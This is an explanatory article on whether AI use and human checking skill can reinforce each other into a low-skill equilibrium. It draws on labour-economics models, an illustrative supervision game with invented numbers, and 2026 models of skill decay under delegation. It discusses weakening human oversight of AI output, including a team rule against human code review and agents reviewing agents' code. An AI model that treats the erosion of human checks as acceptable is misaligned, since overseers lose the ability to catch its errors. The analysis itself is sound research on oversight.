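# AI deployment and human oversight skill: can they hold each other in a low-skill equilibrium?

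## What does it mean for AI use and checking skill to reinforce each other?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on people to catch its mistakes. A lawyer reads the contract that a language model drafted, and a programmer reads the code it wrote before customers run it. This works only while those people can recognise errors, an ability they built largely by doing such work themselves. Because AI now does more of that work, researchers have asked whether AI use and the decline of checking skill could reinforce each other until an economy settles in a *low-skill equilibrium*. In this stable state, workers lack a skill because firms do not reward or use it, and firms do neither because workers lack it.

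Software review is a simple example. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a team that reviews changes to an important software service with the help of an automated analysis tool. Because the tool works well, fewer changes need unaided diagnosis, and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Gan and Gan then ask who will find the faults when the tool fails. Suppose instead that the tool keeps running, and the manager compares the value of human review with its cost. An hour of a reviewer's time costs the same as before, but a reviewer who is out of practice catches fewer faults in that hour. The manager now has less reason to pay for review and lets the smaller changes through unread. The reviewers then get even less practice, so review looks even less worthwhile the next time the manager makes the comparison.

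### Supervised and unsupervised deployment

In *supervised deployment*, AI does the task and a person checks the output before anyone uses it. In *unsupervised deployment*, the output goes into use without an effective human check. Some firms openly choose unsupervised deployment. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a programming team at the software company StrongDM whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". AI agents write the code and run it against test scenarios until it passes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that no human wrote the tests either.

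It can be hard for outsiders to tell which kind of deployment a firm has. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Such a rule would make the deployment supervised, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. Review records are not much more helpful. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. Its counts imply that roughly 13,000 had any recorded review. Of those, 58.77% had been reviewed only by other agents and 10.14% only by humans. These records can miss human review, because a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment.

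The opposite error is to treat a reviewer's sign-off as proof that the work was checked. A deployment is effectively unsupervised if the reviewer approves everything, or reads each line without understanding it. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on how firms can qualify AI agents for use, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't check the work.

### Checking skill, unaided skill and effort

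*Checking skill* is the ability to find and correct errors in AI output. *Unaided skill* is the ability to do the task without AI. *Checking effort* is the time and attention a person actually spends on looking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, keep all three apart in a model of one worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI and check the result, or hand it over and not check. In one version of the model, the chance that the worker notices an AI error is

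$$\phi(s) = 1 - e^{-\alpha s},$$

where $s$ is effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the worker's reliability as a checker. Because the two multiply, detection is zero if either is zero. A worker with $\alpha = 2$ who makes half the possible effort catches about 63% of errors, and halving either number brings that down to 39%. Anyone who sees only the missed errors cannot say which of the two has fallen.

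Both kinds of failure turn up in practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers who could have checked AI code instead judged it by whether it read well or passed its tests, and rubber-stamping grew. But effort does not always drop. Across 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of exchange over AI-generated code than over human-written code, though worse code would also produce more rounds. *3100 Opinions* notes that studies disagree about whether review effort rises or falls, often while using the same dataset.

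In the other case, people check diligently but lack the ability to do it well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports tests in which the AI was wrong and the human right on only 8.9% of items, and simply combining their judgements beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Even a careful person could have added little to the AI's judgements in these tests.

The distinction matters because effort and skill recover at different speeds. A manager can ask for more effort immediately, while lost skill may take months of training to restore. Much of the available evidence cannot distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. For example, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics had introduced it. Gan and Gan point out that the doctors may have lost skill, tried less hard or seen different patients.

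Checking work is a different skill from doing it unaided. A reader can see that a bridge calculation has produced a negative weight without being able to design the bridge. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* is therefore too strict when it makes the ability to do the job without AI the test of whether oversight is real. Still, the two skills are connected, since someone who finds an error usually has to fix it. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker does this by redoing the task by hand. With their default values, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so a worker who delegates everything and catches every error raises the success rate to about 91%. If the same worker could no longer do the task at all, the rate would stay at 65% even with perfect detection.

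### The vocabulary of self-reinforcement

In economics, choices are *strategic complements* when more of one party's action increases the other party's gain from doing more of its own. For example, a customer gains more from carrying a payment card when more shops accept it, and a shop gains more from accepting it when more customers carry it. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no party gains by changing its choice alone. If no checkers are trained and no firm is hiring them, a firm would not profit from trying to hire checkers, and a student would not profit from training as one. In models of change over time, an equilibrium is a state that reproduces itself. A team's skill is in equilibrium in this sense when weekly practice restores exactly what its members forget in a week.

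An equilibrium is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. A pencil balanced on its point is in an unstable equilibrium because a slight push makes it fall. *Bistability* means that a system has two stable states under the same conditions, and its starting point decides which one it reaches. A light switch, for example, can rest either up or down. The *tipping point* is the boundary between the two states. For the switch, it is the position where the slightest push sends it one way or the other.

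*Hysteresis* and *lock-in* both describe changes that are hard to reverse. With hysteresis, a change remains after its cause is removed. For example, a firm that stops review practice in a lean year and later restores the budget may find that its reviewers' skill stays low. With lock-in, a state also outlasts the conditions that produced it, but specifically because each party would be worse off if it changed course alone, just as no single driver can move a country from the left side of the road to the right.

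None of these words implies harm. If the AI hardly ever made mistakes, an economy might be stuck with unsupervised deployment and be no worse off.

### Why some accounts describe complements and others substitutes

In the software team, supervised deployment and checking skill raise each other's value. Skilled reviewers make review worth paying for, and a firm that pays for review gives people a reason and an occasion to be good at it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) appears to contradict this, because it describes delegation and unaided skill as reducing each other. The more learners delegate to AI, the more their unaided skill decays, and the more skilled they are, the less they delegate, because their own work compares better with the AI's.

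Both loops are self-reinforcing. A loop reinforces itself when the product of the signs of its effects is positive, which is true of two positive effects and also of two negative ones. More reliance reduces skill, and less skill increases reliance, so an initial increase in reliance leads to a further increase. Relabelling a variable can turn two positive effects into two negative ones. If we measure unsupervised deployment instead of supervised, both effects in the software example become negative, although nothing about the team has changed.

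A loop with one positive and one negative effect corrects itself, like a thermostat. This is the serious alternative to the idea that AI use and checking skill reinforce each other. If firms responded to weak checking by supervising more closely, or if a shortage of checkers pushed up their pay until more people trained, a fall in skill would prompt changes that restored it.

A self-reinforcing loop does not always produce two stable states. Suppose a 10-point fall in skill leads firms to cut supervision by 5 points, which lowers skill by another 2.5 points. The next round lowers skill by about 0.6 points, and the total decline stops at about 13 points. The loop has made the initial loss somewhat worse but has not created a second stable state. Bistability requires a range in which each round of decline is larger than the one before it.

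The loop in Huang and Vishnoi concerns unaided skill, so it bears on oversight only to the extent that checking skill falls with it. Checking skill and effort are also complements only up to a point. By the formula above, better skill raises the return to a little more effort only while the worker catches fewer than about 63% of errors. Above that level, better skill lowers that return, so a good checker has less reason to look harder. But better skill always raises the return to a given amount of checking compared with none, which is the comparison a firm makes when it decides whether to supervise.

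### The origin of the idea in British training

The phrase is much older than current AI. *The failure of training in Britain* (Finegold and Soskice, 1988) argued that most British enterprises had poorly trained managers and workers and produced low-quality goods and services. It described the country as "trapped in a low-skills equilibrium" (quoted in Sissons, 2020, *The local low-skills equilibrium*). The paper used "equilibrium" to mean a "self-reinforcing network of societal and state institutions" that held down the demand for better skills. These institutions included the organisation of firms and work, industrial relations, financial markets, the political structure and the education and training system.

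They argued that, in practice, changing only one part would achieve little. A company that recruited better-educated workers and trained them further would waste much of the money unless it also changed its management, job design, promotion ladder and way of introducing new technology. A government that improved education without changing the structure of industry would be similarly disappointed.

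People can sustain a low-skill equilibrium while each making sensible choices. Finegold (1999), in *Creating Self-Sustaining, High Skill Ecosystems*, described most managers' choice of low-skill work as a rational response to short-term finance, hostile labour relations and a limited supply of skilled people, even if it hurt the British economy as a whole. Economists call such a cost to people other than the chooser an *externality*. Mac Flynn (2017), in the working paper *A Low Skills Equilibrium in Northern Ireland?*, describes the basic circle, in which workers have no incentive to acquire skills that firms will not use, and firms have no incentive to make more advanced products without skilled workers. He adds that the condition is easy to miss because supply matches demand, so employers report no shortage, and because employment can be high and many of the firms profitable. An economy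 that had stopped checking its AI might likewise have no unfilled vacancies for checkers.

It is unclear how far the British case supports the general idea. Sissons objects that "low-skill equilibrium" is now used more often to describe an outcome, a lot of low-paid and low-skilled work, than to explain it, and that researchers have measured it poorly and paid little attention to change over time. He also cites evidence that highly skilled work grew considerably in parts of the British economy in the early to mid-1990s, only a few years after the diagnosis. Other critics preferred the term low-skill "path", along which individual firms can move. Sissons answers that Finegold and Soskice never claimed complete stasis, only conditions that made a radical shift unlikely. That reading is fair, but it is a weaker claim than bistability. AI researchers can borrow the mechanism Finegold and Soskice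 described in 1988, but they need their own evidence that it holds for AI. The cases also differ in that British firms made simple products because their workers had few skills, whereas a firm with unsupervised AI may produce sophisticated work, and its losses would come from errors that nobody caught.

### Two families of model

Later theorists turned the British diagnosis into formal models. Finegold himself recast it as a game among individuals, company managers and government. According to Mac Flynn, work by Snower and Redding in the 1990s explored how low skills and low-value production interact. In this first family of models, firms and workers invest at the same time, each guessing what the other will do. In the case of AI, a student decides whether to learn to check AI output before knowing whether employers will pay for that skill, and employers choose their systems before knowing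 whom they can hire. The low-skill outcome can arise because workers never learn to check, even if no one loses a skill they already had.

This kind of reinforcement can also work through channels other than skill. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms that replace workers with AI also remove those workers' spending. This shrinks the market for firms that kept their workers and pushes them to automate too. The model has two equilibria, one with high employment and one with automation, and a small corrective policy may not be enough to move the economy out of the automated one.

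In the other family, people gradually lose a skill through disuse because AI has taken over their practice, and the loop can arise within a single person. Huang and Vishnoi show that if a learner's reliance on AI stays fixed, skill drifts to the same level wherever it began. Adding the return effect, so that reliance responds to performance, creates two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation. Two learners who start almost alike can then end up in different states. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) examines the same process from the firm's perspective, where keeping workers engaged reduces output today and affects their later skill.

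The families differ in what could get an economy out of the low-skill equilibrium. If the problem is expectations, a believable promise that firms will hire checkers could in principle get people to start training at once. If people have lost the skill through disuse, changing expectations is not enough, because they have to rebuild the skill through practice, and checks stay weak in the meantime. Real workplaces may well have both problems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people learn to oversee AI by doing routine work, so automating that work deprives the next generation of checkers of their training. Senior checkers may keep their skill for years, so the shortage would appear only as they retire.

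## How can firms' and workers' choices produce two stable outcomes?

In *A Microfoundation for Social Increasing Returns in Human Capital Accumulation*, Acemoglu (1996) models workers who choose their schooling and firms that choose their equipment before they meet at random and share what they produce. Neither side knows its future partner when it invests, so each has to guess what the other side of the labour market will do, and the two cannot sign a contract in advance that rewards the investment. Acemoglu used this timing to explain why the return to one worker's skill can rise with the skill of everyone else. If AI deployment replaces equipment and checking skill replaces schooling, the same timing can produce two stable outcomes.

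### A game with made-up numbers

The numbers in this illustrative game do not come from any study. AI makes an error in 10% of tasks, and each uncaught error costs the firm 50. Checking a task costs 2. Trained checkers catch 80% of errors and untrained ones catch 20%. A firm that supervises its AI pays a trained checker a premium of 1.5 per task, while a firm that doesn't supervise has no use for the skill and pays no premium. Training costs the worker 0.75 per task, spread over all the tasks she will later handle. Each firm commits to a deployment and then meets one worker at random.

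The firm's expected cost per task depends on its deployment and on whom it meets:

| Deployment | Check | Premium | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 0 | 0 | 10% × 50 = 5 | 5 |
| Supervised, trained checker | 2 | 1.5 | 10% × 20% × 50 = 1 | 4.5 |
| Supervised, untrained checker | 2 | 0 | 10% × 80% × 50 = 4 | 6 |

Supervision saves a firm money only if the checker is trained. If a share $t$ of workers has trained, a firm that commits to supervision expects to pay $4.5t + 6(1-t)$. This is less than the 5 it would pay without supervision only when $t$ is above 2/3. A worker who trains earns the premium only if she meets a firm that supervises. If a share $s$ of firms supervises, her expected premium is $1.5s$, which exceeds her training cost of 0.75 only when $s$ is above 1/2.

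Suppose that everyone trains and every firm supervises. If a firm stopped supervising, its cost would rise from 4.5 to 5, and a worker who skipped training would save 0.75 but lose 1.5, so nobody wants to change. Now suppose that nobody trains and no firm supervises. A firm that started supervising would have an untrained worker and pay 6 instead of 5, and a worker who trained would spend 0.75 and gain nothing, so again nobody wants to change. Both outcomes also survive small disturbances. If a tenth of workers did not train in the first case, or a tenth of firms supervised in the second, the rest would still prefer what they were doing.

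There is also an unstable equilibrium in between, with two thirds of workers trained and half of firms supervising. If both shares are above these levels, the economy moves to full training and supervision, and if both are below, it moves to none. If one is above and the other below, the result depends on whether firms or workers adjust faster. Suppose 80% of workers have trained but only 30% of firms supervise. Firms would want to start supervising, while new workers would not want to train. A firm can change its deployment in months, whereas a workforce changes over decades as people enter and leave it, so firms would probably adjust first and the economy would move to full training and supervision. By the same reasoning, an economy with 90% of firms supervising but only 60% of workers trained would move to no training or supervision.

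Firms and workers are both better off with full training and supervision than with neither. Firms save 0.5 per task, and workers earn 0.75 after paying for their training. The total cost to society falls from 5 per task to 3.75 (2 for the check, 1 for missed errors and 0.75 for training). This total leaves out the premium, which only moves money from firms to workers.

### Why reinforcement alone is not enough

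In a *coordination failure*, everyone would gain from a joint change, but nobody will start it alone. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out the general conditions for one and noticed that several very different theories of unemployment had the same structure. They distinguished strategic complementarity, in which more activity by one player gives the others reason to do more, from a *spillover*, which means only that one player's action changes another's payoff. In their model, a game can have several equilibria only if it has strategic complementarity. If the spillovers are also positive everywhere, all players prefer the equilibrium with the most activity.

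Cooper and John also showed that complementarity alone is not sufficient for multiple equilibria. There can be more than one equilibrium only if, at some level of action, a player responds to a one-unit increase by all the other players with an increase of at least one unit. A weaker response magnifies shocks without creating a second equilibrium, as in the earlier example where an initial 10-point fall in skill grew to about 13 points and stopped.

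The condition applies to the product of firms' and workers' responses. The illustration meets it because all its firms are alike, so they all switch at once when the trained share of workers passes two thirds. Real firms differ, so their response would be more gradual.

Whether both outcomes are possible therefore depends on how much firms differ. At a 10% error rate, a firm that loses more than 100 from an uncaught error would supervise even if all its checkers were untrained, and a firm that loses less than 43.75 would not supervise even if all of them were trained. Only firms between these limits base their decision on the skill of the workforce. If more than half of firms were hospitals or banks with losses above 100, every worker would have a reason to train and the low-skill outcome would disappear. If more than half had losses below 43.75, the high-skill outcome would disappear. The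 game therefore best fits an industry where mistakes are moderately and similarly expensive for most employers.

The firms in the illustration also face a yes-or-no choice, which matters in Acemoglu's model too. His model has one equilibrium when firms can buy any amount of equipment, but two, one of them better for everybody, when each firm has to pick one of two technologies. Deployment is often less rigid, because a firm can check only some tasks. If it can tell which tasks are risky, it will keep checking those even if its checkers are not very good, so some demand for checking skill will remain. The game is more convincing for firms that have to redesign a whole process to work either with or without human review.

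### What each side leaves out of its decision

Snower (1996), in *The low-skill, bad-job trap*, described the two externalities behind this kind of trap. A firm that creates a skilled job makes training more attractive, because trained workers are more likely to find skilled work. A worker who trains makes creating skilled jobs more attractive, because firms are more likely to fill them. Firms and workers don't take these benefits to each other into account, so there are too few skilled jobs and skilled workers.

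We can measure both externalities at the illustration's tipping point, where workers are indifferent about training and firms are indifferent about supervising. A worker who trains has a 50% chance of meeting a supervising firm and lowering its cost from 6 to 4.5, so firms gain 0.75 per task on average. A firm that supervises has a two-thirds chance of meeting a trained worker and paying her 1.5, so workers gain 1 per task on average.

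In the low-skill outcome, both of these benefits are zero because a lone trained worker meets no supervising firm and a lone supervising firm meets no trained worker. This makes the trap hard to detect from the effects of small changes. *How Large are the Social Returns to Education?*, which Acemoglu wrote with Joshua Angrist, used compulsory schooling and child labour laws to estimate how much a rise in average schooling benefits other people. The private return to schooling was about 7%, while the additional social return was typically below 1% and not significantly different from zero. This is a reason not to assume that spillovers between workers' skills are large. It is weaker evidence on whether a distant second equilibrium exists, and general schooling may be a poor guide to a specialised skill such as checking AI output.

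### How the error rate decides the number of outcomes

Redding (1996), in *The low-skill, low-quality trap*, replaced Acemoglu's equipment with research and development. Workers invest in skills, firms invest in better products, and each investment raises the return to the other. He found that multiple equilibria may occur for intermediate parameter values. In the checking game, the AI's error rate shows what "intermediate" means. If $e$ is the error rate, the firm's costs per task are

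$$\text{unsupervised: } 50e, \qquad \text{trained checker: } 3.5 + 10e, \qquad \text{untrained checker: } 2 + 40e.$$

A trained checker is worth using when the error rate $e$ is above 8.75%, because $50e$ then exceeds $3.5 + 10e$. An untrained checker is worth using only above 20%, where $50e$ exceeds $2 + 40e$. Between these two rates, a checker is worth using only if the firm expects to meet a trained one, and both outcomes are stable.

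The comparison for society includes the training cost of 0.75 instead of the premium. Checking by trained workers then costs $2.75 + 10e$ per task, which is less than $50e$ when the error rate $e$ is above 6.875%.

| AI error rate | Stable outcomes | Cheaper for society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.875% | Low skill only | Low skill |
| 6.875% to 8.75% | Low skill only | High skill |
| 8.75% to 20% | Both | High skill |
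| Above 20% | High skill only | High skill |

If the AI makes errors in 5% of tasks, unsupervised deployment costs society 2.5 per task, while supervision by trained workers costs 3.25. A policy to preserve checking skills would then waste resources, so the absence of workers with those skills doesn't prove a coordination failure.

At error rates between 6.875% and 8.75%, society loses out even though there is only one equilibrium. At 8%, a trained checker prevents losses of 3.2 per task. Checking and training together cost 2.75, so the check is worthwhile for society, but the firm would have to pay 3.5 for the check and the premium, so it refuses even if every worker has trained. Acemoglu found a similar problem in the single-equilibrium version of his model, where firms and workers invest too little and everyone would gain if they all invested slightly more. Better expectations would not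 help here, but lowering the premium to between 0.75 and 1.2 would make the high-skill outcome possible.

When the AI's error rate is between 8.75% and 20%, a higher error rate lowers the tipping point. At an error rate of 9%, firms supervise only if more than about 92% of workers have trained, while at 15%, one sixth is enough. So as AI improves, an economy that supervises its AI becomes easier to push out of that state, even if the number of trained workers stays the same.

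This can produce hysteresis. Suppose an economy starts with full training and supervision and an AI error rate of 15%, and better AI then lowers the rate to 8%. Firms stop checking, and workers eventually stop training. Firms then give the AI harder work, and its error rate returns to 15%. Unsupervised deployment now costs a firm 7.5 per task, while supervision with untrained checkers costs 8, so firms still don't check. With trained checkers, the cost to society would be 4.25. Firms resume supervision on their own only when the error rate exceeds 20%.

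Two other changes could remove the high-skill outcome at a 10% error rate. If the AI's remaining errors became so subtle that trained checkers caught fewer than 70% of them, no firm would pay for supervision. The same would happen if more than an eighth of the cost of each error fell on customers or other outsiders, because the firm would then bear less than 43.75 of the 50. In that second case, supervision would still be worthwhile for society, but coordination between firms and workers would not restore it because firms would not be liable for the full cost of their errors.

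### Could a firm escape by training its own checkers?

The game assumes that workers pay for their own training. A firm stuck in the low-skill outcome could instead pay the 0.75 itself. If it paid no premium afterwards, its cost would be 3.75 per task, below 5. Economists usually expect firms to underinvest in general skills because competitors can poach the people they train. But in the low-skill outcome no other firm supervises, so no other firm would bid for a trained checker. The worker could still bargain for a share of the gain, since replacing her would be expensive. The firm would still save money if it paid her a premium of less than 1.25.

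This objection is serious and limits where the game applies. If a firm can teach checking in a short course, it has little reason to wait for workers to learn it on their own. The game is more plausible where checking skill takes years to build, as in medicine or engineering, and workers leave before the firm has recovered its investment. In the illustration, a firm that pays for training but no premium must keep the worker for more than three eighths of her checking career to break even. Acemoglu's argument is limited in the same way. He applied it to schooling and general knowledge that people acquire before they know their employer, and he expected firms to account for learning among their own employees.

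### Could firms simply pick the skilled workers?

If firms could see an applicant's skill and choose their deployment after the interview, the low-skill outcome would disappear. Firms would supervise whenever they hired a trained worker, so anyone who trained would be sure of the premium, and everyone would train. The low-skill outcome therefore requires firms to commit before they hire. That assumption fits Acemoglu's firms, which buy machinery they cannot return, better than it fits a firm that can add a review step to its software. Even so, a firm that has promised its customers fast turnaround, or has closed its review department, can't easily rebuild its process around one good applicant.

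Selection also helps when firms do commit first. If trained workers always found the firms that supervise, a few workers who trained by accident would make it profitable for a few firms to supervise. The economy could then leave the low-skill outcome one worker-firm pair at a time, without having to pass a tipping point. Acemoglu similarly argues that in labour markets without frictions, bad equilibria may exist because nobody is trading in skilled labour, but they do not survive if people occasionally make mistakes.

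In Kremer's O-ring model of production, where one weak worker can spoil the whole product, the outcome also depends on what firms can observe. People invest efficiently in their skills if firms can match workers perfectly. When firms cannot observe skill perfectly, people invest too little, and each person's investment raises the return to everyone else's.

Checking skill is hard to observe on the job because most AI output contains no errors. After 20 tasks in the illustration, about 19% of untrained checkers would have missed nothing, and about 33% of trained ones would have missed at least one error. An employer could learn much more from a test with ten planted errors, where a trained checker finds eight on average and an untrained one finds two. Firms may therefore find it easier to select trained checkers than the random matching in the game implies. But someone has to write a realistic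 test, and a firm that has never employed skilled checkers may not know which errors to plant.

### Could contracts share the gain?

A supervising firm with a trained worker saves society 1.25 per task compared with unsupervised deployment. The firm and worker must invest before they meet, so they cannot sign a contract beforehand, although any premium between 0.75 and 2 would leave both better off. A firm could instead announce that it will pay trained checkers a certain wage. In an earlier version of his paper, Acemoglu showed that such posted contracts can restore the efficient outcome if firms fully commit to them and others can see and punish a firm that breaks its promise. If outsiders cannot fully observe the worker's skill and pay, each firm can underpay slightly without detection. When all firms do so, workers have worse alternatives, so firms can cut pay further and workers have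 less reason to invest.

Without a credible promise, changing the size of the premium does not remove the trap, because workers cannot earn a premium from firms that do not supervise. A larger premium makes workers more willing to train but firms less willing to supervise. At a premium of 1, firms will supervise if half of workers are trained, but workers will train only if three quarters of firms supervise. At 1.9, workers will train if about 39% of firms supervise, but firms will supervise only if about 91% of workers are trained. *The Low Skill Trap* (2002) describes the same tension in a model where firms and workers share the gains from a match. Sharing the gains weakens workers' incentive to train, but it encourages firms to create jobs because they also profit from trained workers. The extra jobs can make up for the weaker incentive if firms and workers coordinate; otherwise, the trap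 occurs.

Of the three escapes, selection and in-house training look most likely to work for AI checking, because a single firm can do either on its own. Contracts with people who have not yet trained need more trust, although a large employer or a professional body might manage them. Governments could also subsidise training or supervision. The two-outcome result is therefore strongest for skills that are slow to learn and hard to test, in industries where many small firms share the same pool of workers.

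### Existing models of AI and the demand for checkers

No published model seems to combine a firm's decision to supervise AI with a worker's decision, before meeting the firm, to learn how to check AI's work. The closest models cover only one of these decisions. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) study a firm where junior workers solve the easier problems and senior experts help with the rest. The firm can hire juniors with any level of knowledge from 0 to 1. Juniors with more knowledge cost more, but they ask for help less often, so the firm needs fewer experts.

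AI then takes over all problems up to some level of difficulty $r$ and gets a fraction $h$ of them wrong. Juniors have to validate every AI answer and redo the wrong ones. If solving a problem by hand takes one unit of time, validating takes $t_v$ and redoing takes $t_r$, the firm needs

$$(1 - r) + (t_v + h\,t_r)\,r$$

units of junior time per problem. When this is less than 1, AI saves labour. The firm then hires fewer juniors but wants each of them to know more, because it pays the higher wage to fewer people while their knowledge still saves just as much expert time.

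With one set of values from Xu and colleagues' figures, the firm chooses juniors with a knowledge level of 0.65 before it adopts AI. If the AI then handles half of all problems with a 10% error rate, by their formulas the firm needs 21% less junior time and the best knowledge level for juniors rises to about 0.82. Juniors must also know enough to solve the problems the AI handles, or they could not validate its answers. The firm instead lowers its requirements for juniors if AI works alongside them and extends what they can do, or if it is deployed among the experts.

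In this model, more reliable automation raises the demand for skill. If the error rate in the example falls to 5%, the best knowledge level rises further, to about 0.84. In the checking game, a fall in the error rate eventually makes firms stop checking. The results differ because Xu and colleagues require a human check on every AI answer, on the grounds that an uncaught error may cost far more than the task is worth. Their firms are like the hospitals and banks in the illustration that supervise whatever the skill of the workforce. They also assume that firms observe knowledge perfectly and can always hire the level they want, so workers never have to guess whether training will pay. Together, these assumptions rule out a low-skill trap, and the model cannot be used to determine whether one would arise without them.

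Hiring data do not settle which description is right. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by roughly 9–10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less, while senior employment barely changed. The drop fits Xu and colleagues' prediction of fewer and better junior checkers, but firms would also need fewer juniors if they had stopped checking much of the AI's output. To distinguish the two, we would need to know what the remaining juniors do and how many errors they catch.

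In *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, Hidalgo-Pérez (2026) assumes that AI offers every worker the same potential gain, but that workers with less expertise spend more effort validating its output. In the paper's calibration with mature AI, the gain just offsets this effort at an expertise level of about 0.54. A senior worker at 0.70 therefore benefits from AI, while a junior at 0.15 spends more effort on supervision than AI saves. Supervision also takes more effort as AI improves, because validating more sophisticated output requires deeper knowledge. The checking game leaves out this effect by keeping the trained workers' catch rate fixed at 80%.

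Firms in this model do not invest in AI for workers below the threshold, an outcome Hidalgo-Pérez calls a "low-adoption trap". This is almost the reverse of the low-skill outcome in the checking game, where firms deploy AI widely without the check. But even when firms do not invest, workers under pressure to meet output targets can still use freely available AI tools and pass on the results without validating them. These workers have little time left to learn, so their expertise falls towards a low level and stays there.

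Whether a worker ends up below the threshold depends mainly on her resources and on how fast the technology changes. In the calibration, workers with savings and secure jobs can spend up to 50% of their time learning, and workers without them only 8%. Hidalgo-Pérez's formula for long-run expertise doesn't include initial expertise, so two workers with the same resources end up at the same level even if one begins as an expert and the other as a novice. In the checking game, however, two economies with identical firms, workers and AI can reach different outcomes if they start with different shares of trained workers.

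## When does loss of practice make reliance on AI self-sustaining?

In the checking game, a trained worker never loses the ability to check. But real skills fade without practice, and AI takes over much of the work that provides it. Several models from 2026 therefore let people's skill and their reliance on AI change together. All of them have two stable states under some conditions, but they differ on how broad those conditions are and how hard it is to return to the high-skill state.

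### A learner who can delegate

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, describe a learner who faces the same kind of task again and again. Each time she either does it herself or hands it to AI, and an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, scores the result. Her unaided skill is $\theta$, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. She delegates a share $p$ of the tasks, and the AI's skill $\theta_a$ stays fixed. The error in a piece of work is the squared distance from perfection, so it is $(1-\theta)^2$ for the learner and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ for the AI. Her skill then changes over time at the rate

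$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\,p\,\theta\big]\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

The term $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is practice. It happens only on the tasks she keeps, and it teaches her more when she has more left to learn. The term $\Delta p\theta$ is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with the skill she has to lose. $\Delta$ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The share she delegates changes at the rate

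$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]\,p(1-p).$$

She delegates more when the AI's error is smaller than hers and less when it is larger, and $\kappa$ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep $\theta$ and $p$ between 0 and 1 and slow their changes near those limits.

Without AI, $p$ is zero and skill climbs to 1 from any positive starting point. Once the learner can delegate, a second stable state appears, with no skill and full delegation. Between the two states is a *saddle*, an equilibrium that the system approaches only if it starts exactly on a particular line. That line is the tipping point. Starting points on one side of it lead to full skill, and those on the other side lead to full delegation. The tipping point is a line rather than a single value because skill and delegation both change.

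At the saddle, neither skill nor delegation changes. Delegation stops changing when the learner is as good as the AI, $\theta = \theta_a$. At that skill level, gains from practice equal losses from forgetting when $(1-p)(1-\theta_a) = \Delta p\theta_a$. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a relative decay $\Delta$ of 2, this becomes $0.5(1-p) = p$, so the saddle is at skill 0.5 and delegation $p = 1/3$. The boundary through the saddle allows less initial delegation for people with less skill. A learner who starts at skill 0.2 ends up with no skill if she initially delegates more than about 7% of her tasks.

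A learner's early progress does not show which side of the boundary she is on, because learners on both sides can improve at first. With $\kappa = 3$, the value Huang and Vishnoi use, a learner who starts at skill 0.2 and delegates 10% of her tasks improves until her skill reaches roughly 0.4. By then she delegates about 40% of her tasks, and her skill starts to fall because she forgets more than she gains from practice. A learner who starts by delegating 5% becomes more skilled than the AI while she still does about 80% of her tasks herself, and from then on she delegates progressively less.

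Better AI widens the range of starting conditions that lead to low skill. To avoid that outcome, the learner has to overtake the AI before delegation takes away too much of her practice. A better AI is harder to overtake, and its larger lead also makes her hand work over faster. Someone with a skill of 0.8 can delegate more than a third of her tasks to an AI of skill 0.5 and still return to full skill. If the AI's skill is also 0.8, the limit is about 11%.

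However, better AI also reduces the error in the low-skill state. Someone who delegates everything has an error of 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5, but only 0.01 if it is 0.9. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts below the AI's level and uses it will eventually do worse than one who never had it, but the proof assumes that practice eventually leads to perfect skill. If the highest skill people could reach were below the AI's, delegation would rise from every starting point and the high-skill state would not exist.

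### When people copy each other

The learner in this model knows how large her own errors and the AI's are. In a workplace, people may instead look at how well their colleagues are doing. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, study a population in which each person works either with AI or without it. Their payoffs are

$$\pi_H = b_h s, \qquad \pi_A = b_a - c\,x,$$

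where $s$ is a person's unaided skill, $b_h$ is the value of expert work, $b_a$ is the basic benefit of AI and $x$ is the share of people who use it. The term $cx$ is *crowding*, the fall in the value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar things with similar tools. From time to time, each person compares herself with a randomly chosen colleague, and she is more likely to copy the colleague's way of working if it pays better. People also switch at random at a low rate $m$. Skill moves towards 1 in those who work without AI and towards a floor $\eta$ in those who use it.

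Once skills have adjusted, average skill is $1-(1-\eta)x$. If people who work without AI have this average skill, the advantage of using AI is

$$b_a - b_h + \Gamma x, \qquad \Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c.$$

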